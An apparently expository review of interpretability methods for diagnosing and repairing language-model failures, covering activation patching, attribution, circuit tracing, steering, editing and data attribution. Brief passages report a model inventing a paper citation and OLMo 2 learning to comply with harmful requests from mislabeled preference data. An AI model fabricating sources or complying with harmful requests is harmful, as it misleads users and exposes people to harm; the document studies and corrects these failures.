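Patching assumes that the model could plausibly have produced the altered activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this assumption fails. Suppose natural activations have two numbers and always lie within a distance of 1 from zero. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from zero. Grant and colleagues found that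 three common methods produce such unnatural activations in real models. These are harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but they can also trigger computations that the model never uses on real prompts.

The risk is greatest when someone patches only one chosen direction of an activation. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first encodes which policy page is present, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 in every ordinary run, but would push the model towards "14" if it were positive. The activation is (−1, 0) in the failing run and (1, 0) in the good run, so copying the whole activation changes only the first number and doesn't affect the answer.

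Now suppose the developer copies only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The difference between the runs is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the model answers "14". The patch changed the answer by activating a dormant pathway that had nothing to do with the error, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the diagonal direction controls the refund period.

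Makelov and colleagues described this trap in 2023 as an "interpretability illusion". In a reply, Wu and colleagues disputed how common it is in practice. Liu and Chen (2026) provide evidence on both sides in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which patches depended on them.

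They then used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it gives the desired answer. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of the successful patches relied mainly on the planted pathways, except when the pathways kept every neuron within its normal range. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Because the direction is trained only to produce the desired answer, the method readily finds a shortcut if one exists.

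The results for unmodified models favour Wu and colleagues. At most 0.8% of successful patches relied on neurons outside their normal range for any standard method, and none did when Liu and Chen copied the whole activation at a position. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on the verb task looked suspicious after Liu and Chen had barred the search from the most obvious directions. But their check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of neurons was unusual, compared with 80–94% of those with neurons outside their normal range. Dormant pathways that rely on unusual combinations could therefore be common without anyone having noticed.

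Measuring how unusual a patched activation looks is not a reliable safeguard. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags activations that lie far from their normal range, as measured by Mahalanobis distance. In Liu and Chen's tests, the same kind of measure separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones with an AUC of 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model, task and pathway. Holding later neurons within their normal ranges and checking whether the answer persisted worked better, but this also missed most pathways of the second kind. The simplest precaution is to patch whole head outputs or whole activations, and to distrust a trained direction if patching the complete activation has no effect.

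### Long conversations and agents

These tests require a matched good run, and Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* that suitable pairs are often hard to construct for real failures. In a long conversation, for example, the assistant may have mentioned the 30-day period in an earlier reply. If the developer removes the outdated page but keeps that reply, the model can still copy "30" from it. If the model rewrites the reply, the wording and length will probably change, and the positions in the two runs will no longer line up.

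Comparing two runs is harder with an agent, because a different page can change the next tool call, the data it returns and the steps that follow. The two runs may soon have little in common. To limit this, the developer can keep the saved transcript and change only one passage shortly before the first wrong step, but has to find that step first.

Long prompts also make patching difficult. The agent tasks that Tan and colleagues studied had prompts averaging 12,374 tokens, while TransformerLens defaults to a context length of 2,048 tokens for the Qwen3 models they used. For a prompt of that average length, patching the residual stream at every position and layer of a 32-layer model would take about 396,000 runs. At one run per second, testing a single failure would take more than four and a half days.

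### Estimating patches from gradients

Attribution patching reduces this cost by estimating the effect of each patch instead of running it. The developer runs both prompts once, then computes the gradient of the failing run's score, which gives the slope of the score with respect to every activation. For an activation $a$, the estimate is

$$\text{effect}\approx(a_{\text{good}}-a_{\text{failing}})\cdot\frac{\partial\,\text{score}}{\partial a}$$

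Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every head, layer and position from just two forward runs and one backward pass. Heimersheim and Nanda mention this method and a refinement called AtP* as ways to speed up the search in large models.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from the failing value to the good one, which is often false for attention. Suppose a head splits its attention between the two policy pages, and its score for the outdated page is 6 higher than for the current one. Softmax gives the outdated page a weight of 0.998. Patching the head's query with the good run's value changes the 6 to −2, which lowers the weight to 0.119, a fall of 0.88. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a fall of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, and the head would look irrelevant even though patching switches most of its attention to the current page.

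The estimate can also be too large. If the two scores start out equal, the slope is 0.25, so the same change of 8 gives a predicted fall of 2, but the weight can't fall by more than 0.5. Small errors also matter more when effects nearly cancel. If a head adds 2.0 to the score by one route and subtracts 1.9 by another, overestimating the first by 10% triples the total from 0.1 to 0.3.

Averaging the slope over several points between the two values makes the estimate more accurate. In the first attention example, the slopes at 5, 3, 1 and −1 average 0.111, which gives a predicted fall of 0.89, close to the true 0.88. This takes four backward passes instead of one, but that is still far less computation than running thousands of separate patches. The developer can use the estimates to rank the heads and then patch the top 50 or so. The developer should also patch a random sample of the low-ranked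 heads, because any head that the gradient wrongly scores near zero would otherwise go untested.

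## How many real failures do internal signals explain?

Estimating effects from gradients is fast enough for researchers to study hundreds of failures. In April 2026, Tan and colleagues did so with a method that doesn't need a matching run in which the model succeeds. They collected 926 wrong answers from four benchmarks and found that about 196 suited the method. Most of those showed a recognisable pattern, except in mathematics.

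### Tracing the gap back to the prompt

The method, contrastive attribution, divides a logit difference among the tokens and activations that produced it, starting from the first wrong token in the answer. For each failure, four large language models proposed which token that was, and people checked the majority's choice. On three of the benchmarks, at least two models picked the same token in 56–74% of cases, and at least two came within three tokens of each other in 87–89%.

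The researchers then looked for a contrast token that would have put the answer back on course. They tried the model's ten most probable tokens first, then the top ten of a larger model from the same family, and otherwise chose one by hand. In the refund case, the wrong token is "30" and the contrast token is "14", so the quantity to explain is the gap of 1.4:

$$\Delta\ell=\ell_{\text{wrong}}-\ell_{\text{contrast}}, \qquad R_i=\sum_k h_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial\,\Delta\ell}{\partial h_{i,k}}$$

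Here $h_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th number in the activation at position $i$, and the derivative is the slope of the gap with respect to that number. The result, $R_i$, is the position's relevance, which is positive if the activation favours the wrong token and negative if it favours the contrast token. An activation with the numbers 2 and −1 and slopes of 0.6 and 0.3 has a relevance of 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Attribution patching gives the same formula with the sign reversed if every "good" value is zero, so relevance roughly estimates how much the gap would shrink if the activation were set to zero.

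Tan and colleagues slightly modify the ordinary slopes using *AttnLRP*, a set of relevance propagation rules that Achtibat and colleagues (2024) developed. A head multiplies an attention weight by a value, and ordinary slopes would credit each factor with the whole product. If the weight is 0.2 and the value is 5, the product is 1 but the credits add up to 2. AttnLRP halves each factor's credit and also changes the slopes of other steps. It takes about as much computation as a single backward pass.

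At the embedding layer, the relevances form a heat map of the prompt. At later layers, they become the nodes of a graph, and each edge shows how much of one position's relevance comes from a position in an earlier layer. Finding the edges would normally take one backward pass per position. Tan and colleagues process several positions in one batch, which cut the time for a 1,508-token prompt on their smallest model from 6.2 to 2.7 seconds. Microsoft's *Debug-XAI* includes the software and a browser interface but not the failure traces, so other researchers can't easily recheck the diagnoses.

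### From 926 failures to 196

| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures | Usable | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following explicit instructions | Qwen3-0.6B, 1.7B and 4B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | agent tasks with tools | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | mathematics problems | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

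About 196 cases, or 21% of the total, were usable. The most common obstacle was the lack of a suitable contrast token, which the researchers couldn't find for about two-thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2. On EvalPlus, they more often failed to identify the first wrong token. They also excluded answers that never ended and pairs whose logit difference didn't meet a threshold.

This selection favours near misses. A failure qualified only if changing one token would have let the model recover, so the model had to be capable of a better answer. The refund case would easily qualify. A chatbot's patronising tone would not, because no single token causes it, and neither would failure at a task the model can't do. Any success rate from this study therefore applies only to the 196 usable failures, not to the other 730, which nobody analysed.

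The models are also very small by current standards. The researchers switched off the models' written reasoning on every benchmark except GAIA2, to keep the answers simple enough to annotate. When they switched it back on for 21 IFEval cases, 16 kept the same diagnosis. Of the other five, one produced an endless answer, and the wrong token or its contrast changed in four.

### What the heat maps showed

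On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heat map alone was enough to reveal a pattern in most of the usable cases. On MATH, a substantial share remained unexplained even after the researchers had examined the graph. The numbers of cases in their checks of agreement between two annotators give a rough idea of the proportions:

| Benchmark | Cases checked | Counted as explained |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 21 | 18 |
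| EvalPlus | 53 | 36 |
| MATH | 16 | 5 |

Together that is 59 of 90, or about two-thirds. If the same share held for all 196 usable cases, the method would have explained about 130 of the 926 failures, or 14%. These counts are approximate, because the annotators made some of the judgements before they settled their definitions. At that stage they agreed only 47–71% of the time on whether a case was explained. After discussing the categories, they agreed on 88% of another 34 coding cases.

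The explained failures fell into two patterns, which could occur together. In the more common pattern, a relevant token had too little influence. For example, one prompt asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and forbade commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where " and" would have followed the rule. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but its relevance was not negative, whereas in Qwen3-4B it clearly was.

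In the other pattern, an irrelevant token had too much influence. A coding task asked for the even digits between two numbers, which could come in either order. The model started its loop at the first number, `a`, instead of the smaller one, and the heat map showed high relevance for the "(a" in the function's definition. This pattern was more common in code and agent tasks, usually alongside the first pattern.

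The graph helped in some cases where the heat map didn't. In one, the model should have started its answer with a pair of angle brackets but wrote "First", which had a logit 5.25 higher. The relevance supporting the brackets jumped from 6.7 to 14.0 at layer 16 and briefly overtook the relevance supporting "First". Several large additions in later layers then put "First" ahead again. A developer can see from this which layers to examine, but not why those layers favoured "First".

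Mathematics may be harder because the graph treats each activation as a single unit. In one failure, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then chose "0" instead of "1" as the next digit. Every number in the expression affects the answer, so a heat map that highlights them all is accurate but doesn't help explain the error. The error presumably arose in the arithmetic, and tracing it would require a method that analyzes individual neurons.

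Tan and colleagues also tried to sort 23 of the harder cases automatically. Sorting by how relevance built up across layers gave three loose groups, one with only three cases, but the groups were almost unrelated to where the relevance came from. For now, a person has to read each graph. They suggest aiming repairs at the last six to eight layers, where the largest changes occurred. That seems premature, since those layers may only be responding to earlier ones.

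### Does "underweighted" name a cause?

In every failure in the study, the wrong token had a higher logit than the contrast token, so the support for the right answer was always too weak. Suppose the heat map for the refund chat gives the outdated page a relevance of +2.9 and the current page −1.5. An annotator could say that the model underweighted the current page or that it overweighted the outdated one, but both descriptions mostly restate that 2.9 is larger than 1.5.

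The labels would be more informative with an independent standard for how much weight a token should get, and larger models provide a rough one. On average, the instruction words had no negative relevance in Qwen3-0.6B but clearly did in the 1.7B and 4B models. Relevance became negative across the instruction, the question and the answer so far in the failures that the larger models corrected, but hardly changed in the failures they didn't correct.

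Some of this change was inevitable, because a corrected answer needs a negative logit difference and relevance divides up that difference. It is more useful to know that the instruction words were part of the change. But the larger models differ from the smallest one in every parameter, so the comparison can't show that the instruction's weight caused the corrections. The researchers also chose these cases because the smallest model had failed on them, so almost any other competent model would probably do better.

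Tan and colleagues got stronger evidence by intervening on 60 failures from all four benchmarks. They masked the tokens with the highest relevance one at a time until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction. This always worked and took 1.7 tokens on average. When they ranked tokens by ordinary gradients instead, it took 3.7 and worked in 96.7% of cases. The high-relevance tokens therefore affect the prediction, which an attention map cannot establish.

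However, masking a token that pushes towards the wrong answer tests only whether that token had influence, not whether a relevant token had too little, which was the most common diagnosis. To test that in the comma example, the researchers could strengthen the instruction, perhaps by repeating it, and see whether the comma disappears. The model's new first choice after masking also didn't have to be correct. The researchers don't report how many random tokens they would have had to mask to change the first choice, and on an IFEval prompt of about 54 tokens, removing almost any two could change something.

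The relevance scores depend partly on arbitrary choices. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's rules for products can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. For example, a network can compute 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 in more than one order, and the credit is halved between the two factors at each multiplication. If the network multiplies 3 by 4 first, the numbers 2, 3 and 4 get scores of 12, 6 and 6. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, they get 6, 6 and 12. A small difference in relevance between the two policy pages is therefore poor evidence that one mattered more.

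Causes are similarly hard to identify with tools that describe activations in words or features. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary transcripts, such as a coding mistake caused by misleading parameter names. They edited the prompts and sampled 30 responses to each version to see which edits changed the behaviour. An AI agent then tried to predict the effect of each edit, either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools that read the model's activations.

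None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually mentioned the prompt feature and the behaviour, both of which the agent could already see in the transcript, but almost never how one led to the other. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test contrastive attribution, which at least scores the link between a token and an output. The behaviours they tested were simple, and they still see value in such tools where nobody can check the answer by rerunning the model. The developer of the refund assistant can rerun it, so they should treat "the model underweighted the current page" as a suggestion for the next experiment.

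### Anthropic's attribution graphs

The heat maps above show which tokens mattered, but not what the model computed from them. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic presented a more ambitious method that traces an answer through features with readable labels. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Circuit Tracing*. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates what the feed-forward layers do instead of rebuilding an activation:

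$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}a^{\ell'}$$

The first step reads the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ and computes how active each feature is. JumpReLU sets activities below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The second step adds up the contributions of features from this layer and all earlier ones to approximate the feed-forward output. The transcoder is trained much like a sparse autoencoder. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

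Replacing the feed-forward layers with these features makes the model more readable but often changes its output. In a small 18-layer test model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, in a sample that left out the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore fix the attention weights at their original values and add the missing part of each feed-forward output back as an "error node", which has no interpretation. The corrected model reproduces the original output exactly, but it would do so even with poor features, because the error nodes make up any difference.

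If the attention weights and rescaling are held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activity times a weight. If a feature for "30-day period" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.4 to a feature that promotes the token "30", it adds 0.8. The full graph can have millions of these edges, so the researchers prune it. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains.

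In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model computed. A trained reader could often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, but needed more time for testing.

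This one-quarter figure isn't comparable with the two-thirds from the failure study. The Anthropic researchers wanted an account of the intermediate steps, while Tan and colleagues accepted a recognisable pattern in a heat map. The Anthropic researchers also chose most of their prompts for reasons other than the model having failed on them.

One of their cases, however, is a real failure. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When someone asked the model to name a paper by a certain researcher, it made one up. The graph suggested that the name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, although the model couldn't recall a suitable paper. This diagnosis is much more useful than a highlighted name because it distinguishes recognizing the researcher from recalling a paper.

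The researchers treat each graph as a source of hypotheses and test them on the original model. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. More general tests gave weaker support. When Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the original model and the corrected replacement model, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers.

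For the refund case, the fixed attention weights would be the biggest drawback. The graph could show "30" moving from the outdated page to the answer, but not why a head attended to that page. A later extension addresses this by splitting the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, which is possible because the score is a dot product of a query and a key. The developer could then learn, for instance, that "refund period" at the end of the sentence matched "number of days" on the outdated page.

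*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also warns against generalising from one graph. It traced every correctly answered prompt in the simple "John and Mary" task separately, in three models, and found that no single circuit explained them all. The circuits changed systematically with the form of the prompt, but they fell into a small number of groups. If the circuits behind refund failures can be grouped in the same way, a developer with a hundred failures might need to study only one or two from each group.

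### Long prompts

Support assistants usually work with prompts much longer than the sentence about Dallas. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven attribution methods on longer inputs, mostly with Llama-2-7B. They hid an invented password in irrelevant text and asked the model for it. After checking that the answer was right, they measured how much of the total attribution score each method gave to the password sentence, the instructions and the question.

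Even in short prompts, over half of the score went to irrelevant text. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods did little better than giving every token the same score, and at 10,000 tokens the irrelevant share could exceed 90%. Much of that share went to words such as "the" and "of" and to sentence boundaries.

The 90% figure may be less of a problem for a developer who looks only at the top few tokens. Suppose 100 relevant tokens score 1 point each and 9,900 irrelevant tokens score 0.1 each. The irrelevant tokens then receive 990 of the 1,090 points, or 91%, although every relevant token ranks above them. The concentration on common words is a more serious problem, because those words can appear near the top of the list.

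AttnLRP wasn't among the seven methods, so these results don't directly contradict the GAIA2 findings. The masking test includes some GAIA2 cases, but Tan and colleagues don't report them separately. Their heat maps also leave out special tokens, such as the start token, which would otherwise dominate the maps. A developer could run the password test on their own model and prompt length before relying on any heat map.

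Zhang and colleagues propose a method that finds the smallest changes in attention scores that make a chosen output more likely. It improved results on their tests by 10–30%. The experiment that led to the method closely resembles the refund case. They put three contradictory passwords in one prompt, and the first was the model's most likely answer. As they raised the second password's attention scores, its probability rose from about 14% to 40%, and it became the model's answer.

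Increasing attention to the neglected text comes closer to testing underweighting than masking does, but it shows only that extra attention was enough to change the answer. The original preference could still have had another cause, such as the position of the first password.

### Reasoning spread over many steps

Attribution to the prompt can also mislead when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. If the refund assistant first writes "The policy allows 30 days", its answer may depend mostly on that sentence and very little on either page directly. Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that standard methods discard the influence of earlier generated text and add up only the direct influence of the prompt.

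Their method, CAGE, keeps both. For each generated sentence, it sets negative influences to zero and rescales the rest so they add up to 1. For example, the answer might get 0.80 of its influence from the reasoning sentence, 0.15 from the current page and 0.05 from the outdated one, while the reasoning sentence gets 0.90 from the outdated page and 0.10 from the current one.

| Page | Direct influence | Influence through the reasoning | Total |
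|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 0.05 | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Current | 0.15 | 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 | 0.23 |

Judged by direct influence alone, the current page would look three times as important as the outdated one. For longer chains, a single formula covers all the paths:

$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

$A$ contains the direct influences, $A^2$ those that pass through one intermediate sentence, $A^3$ those that pass through two, and so on. $I$ is the identity matrix. Ameisen and colleagues use the same sum to rank the nodes in their graphs. On Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, CAGE improved the measured faithfulness of existing methods by up to 40% on average.

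CAGE sets negative influences to zero, which keeps the sums stable but removes what contrastive attribution is used to find. If the current page makes "30" less likely, CAGE records no influence from that page. A developer couldn't use it to discover that the word "commas" had failed to make a comma less likely.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method that divides the written reasoning into steps, leaves out one at a time and measures how the probability of each later step changes. It then fits linear equations to the results. Across five datasets and four reasoning models, its attribution scores matched the models' behaviour more closely than those of other methods. The first and last steps often had a special influence.

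Leaving out one step at a time can miss duplicates, such as two mentions of the 30-day period, just as patching one head at a time can. The paper also leaves for future work whether these patterns differ between right and wrong answers. Tan and colleagues' method needs a single token at which the answer went wrong, so they likewise name errors that build up over several steps as a next problem.

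## Does finding the internal cause let a developer fix the model?

Suppose patching shows that five heads carry "30" from the outdated page to the end of the refund answer. The developer can't use the patch as a repair, because it copies activations from a run without the outdated page. If the developer could produce that run for every customer, there would be no error to fix. A repair has to work on new chats without changing answers that are already correct.

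Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested four ways of turning internal signals into corrections, and none fixed more than a minority of the errors. These results support a narrower conclusion than the claim that interpretability doesn't help with repairs, which the paper is often cited to support.

### Missed emergencies

The task was clinical triage, in which the model had to read a message about a patient and recommend urgent action if needed. A physician wrote half of the 400 cases, and 132 of those contained a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. The other half were real messages from Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, and only 12 of them contained a hazard. Three physicians agreed on the labels. A program counted a hazard as detected if the model's answer contained a phrase like "call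 911" or "urgent care".

Steerling-8B, the model behind Clarity, detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%), and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct detected 65 (45%). Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations at layer 23 separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract 45% from 98% and call the result a knowledge-action gap of 53 percentage points. That subtraction mixes two measures, since AUC depends on the harmless cases too and the 45% doesn't. The gap in accuracy is still large, with the probe right in 96% of cases and Qwen in 70%.

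Steerling-8B computes a strength between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 named concepts and adds up the concepts' vectors, weighted by those strengths. In concept bottleneck steering, the researchers picked 20 concepts linked to the type of hazard and overwrote their strengths. For Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 and set 20 hazard-related features to their average strength in detected hazards, or to twice that.

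The other two methods are nearly identical. Both take the average activation for detected hazards, subtract the average for missed ones, scale the difference to length 1 and add it to the last token's activation with strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h+\alpha\,\frac{\bar h_{\text{detected}}-\bar h_{\text{missed}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{detected}}-\bar h_{\text{missed}}\rVert}$$

The paper calls this "activation patching" when it is applied at layer 22, which the researchers chose with the logit lens, and "truthfulness separator vector steering" when it is applied at layer 23, where the probe did best. Both versions are actually steering, because neither copies an activation from another run.

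| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards broken |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering, best strength | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Concept steering, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Layer 22 direction, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Layer 22 direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Layer 23 direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
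| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Layer 23 direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The concept steering rows cover only the physician-written cases. Oddly, the best strength there was zero, which means switching the hazard concepts off.

### How much of this is the methods' fault?

Qwen detected some of the hazards it was scored as missing. It often wrote things like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which wasn't on the list of phrases used for matching. When Basu and colleagues improved the matching, Qwen's detections rose from 65 to 105. About half of the errors that steering was supposed to correct were therefore differences in wording, and some of the corrections may have been only changes in wording.

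The concept steering result looks like sampling noise. After the researchers suppressed random concepts, Steerling-8B detected 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously detected. Its original detection rate on these cases was 36%. The new answers hardly depended on the old ones, which is about what one would expect from asking the unmodified model again, since it sampled its baseline answers. A rerun with a different random seed would settle this, but the paper doesn't report one.

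The sparse autoencoder was poor. It had 16,384 features and fewer than four training tokens per feature, and about 1,455 features were active at once, roughly 9% where 1% is more usual. Still, even a crude edit should change something, and this one changed no output, even at double strength. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, but compensation is rarely that complete. A bug that kept the edit from reaching the model would produce the same result, so I would want to see that the logits moved before drawing conclusions from the unchanged outputs.

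Steering at high strength probably had a real effect. At strength 5, the layer 23 direction corrected 10 more cases than it broke, while a random direction broke 6 more than it corrected. At strength 10, where steering did best, the researchers ran out of computing time for the random control. They also computed the direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, which tends to inflate the results, and they don't report what steering did to the 256 harmless cases. A model that answered "call 911" to everything would correct all 79 missed hazards and break none of the 65 detected ones, so the table can't show whether steering improved Qwen's judgement or only made it more likely to treat any case as an emergency.

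The study is good evidence that an accurate probe doesn't necessarily give developers a way to fix the model. It is weak evidence that steering can't work, because it covers only one task and two small models, often with unsuitable settings.

Even steering at the rates in the best row would do more harm than good in most products. The assistant in the earlier detector example gave 200 wrong answers in 10,000. Correcting 24% of the wrong answers and breaking 6% of the right ones would fix 48 and break about 600. At those rates, steering every answer helps overall only if more than a fifth of them are wrong. Steering only the answers that a detector flags is safer. With 160 wrong and 490 right answers flagged, it would fix about 38 and break about 30, a gain that hardly justifies the effort.

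### Readable but unused

The probe's accuracy is weaker evidence of Qwen's knowledge than it seems. The AUC was already 0.96 at layer 0, where the model has done little processing. The probe used an average over all the tokens in the prompt, so it could have relied largely on which words the prompt contained.

The probe could also have been detecting who wrote the message. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A rule that flags every physician-written case would catch 92% of the hazards and clear 73% of the harmless cases, for an AUC of 0.83. The probe did better than that, so it must also have detected something else, but the paper doesn't report its AUC separately for physician-written cases and real messages.

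The probe also learned what these physicians counted as a hazard from hundreds of labelled cases, while Qwen had only a prompt, so some of the knowledge is in the probe. In the refund case, the context contains the dates of both policies, so a probe could learn to work out from the activations which page is current. The model's later layers may never compare them.

Steering along a probe's direction can fail when later layers mostly ignore that direction. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first records whether the page has expired, and later layers ignore it. Each unit of the second raises the score of "14" relative to "30" by 3 logits. A probe for expiry might learn the direction (0.99, 0.1), because the two numbers tend to rise together. Adding that direction once changes the gap between the scores by only 0.3 logits. Closing a gap of 1.4 logits takes nearly five times as much,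 which pushes the first number far outside its normal range.

Basu and colleagues steered along a direction that separated detected hazards from missed ones with an AUC of 0.814, not the direction that separates hazards from harmless cases. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.50.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that locating the cause can be useless for intervening on it. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, by Zhang and colleagues, arranges more than 200 papers around the natural plan of locating the cause first and then intervening.

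Researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete. To locate each fact, they added noise to the subject's embeddings, restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability this recovered. To change the fact, they used ROME, a method that rewrites one feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a chosen new answer. If a fact's location mattered for editing, edits should have worked best in the layers where restoring helped most.

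At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. This is partly because ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little for other editing methods, and for erasing or strengthening a fact, where it explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

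Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. For example, a habit of answering "30" might come mostly from layer 10, but a change at layer 20 could still raise the score for "14" above the score for "30". A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited location matters for the behaviour, as *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) concludes.

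Later results are mixed on whether tracing finds the best layers to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with editing in two models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing results were strongly correlated across layers in LLaDA (0.98) but much less so in Dream (0.33). In Gemma 3, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that edits succeeded 95.2% of the time in layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% in the last three layers. A developer editing a fact should therefore try several layers and measure the results.

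Fine-tuning can also change which parts of the model cause a failure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked which parts of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B mattered for a task while they trained the models on it. The set of important attention parts changed a great deal, and the set of important feed-forward parts changed much less. A developer who trains only the attention heads that patching identified before fine-tuning may therefore prevent the model from using better ones.

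Location may matter more when the aim is to erase something for good. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) controlled where models stored facts. They trained the models on the personal details of invented people, and training on each group of people could change only that group's own 5% of the eligible parameters. They then tested three existing methods for making a model forget. The best, SimNPO, suppressed email addresses almost as well as a method that knew the true location, but it barely targeted the right parameters (an AUC of 0.515, against 0.915). After further training on other people's details, more of the suppressed addresses came back with SimNPO than with the method that knew the location. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the two methods resisted recovery equally well.

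So a repair can pass every output test and still leave the old fact recoverable. But Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store facts in such distinct places. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) found that three unlearning methods did less damage to other knowledge in models that represent different knowledge more separately.

### Following a behaviour back to its training data

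The best-measured repairs change the training data. In preference training, a model sees pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected, and learns to make the accepted one more likely. During this stage, Ai2's OLMo 2 7B began complying with harmful requests it had previously refused if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Xiao and Aranguri (2026), traced the change to particular training pairs.

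Researchers collected 150 prompts that a model refused before a training stage and complied with after it. They ran both answers to each prompt through the earlier model, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted the refusal's average from the compliant answer's. The mean of these differences gave a direction for compliance. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they then subtracted the rejected answer's average from the accepted answer's and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of the result to that direction. The top-ranked pairs had harmful prompts, with accepted answers that complied and rejected answers that refused, so the labels appeared to be mistakes.

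| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful responses | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | none found in mathematics, instruction following or refusal of harmless requests |
| Swap their labels | 78% | small drop in mathematics |
| Drop the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% | no drop in mathematics |

Each figure comes from repeating the training stage and testing on 120 new prompts. A simpler remedy is to have a language model judge the pairs. A judge that scored toxicity and a method based on gradients both did worse than the probe when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but better when they removed the fewest. A judge that looked for pairs with the refusal on the wrong side might have narrowed the gap. Scoring the data cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the toxicity judge.

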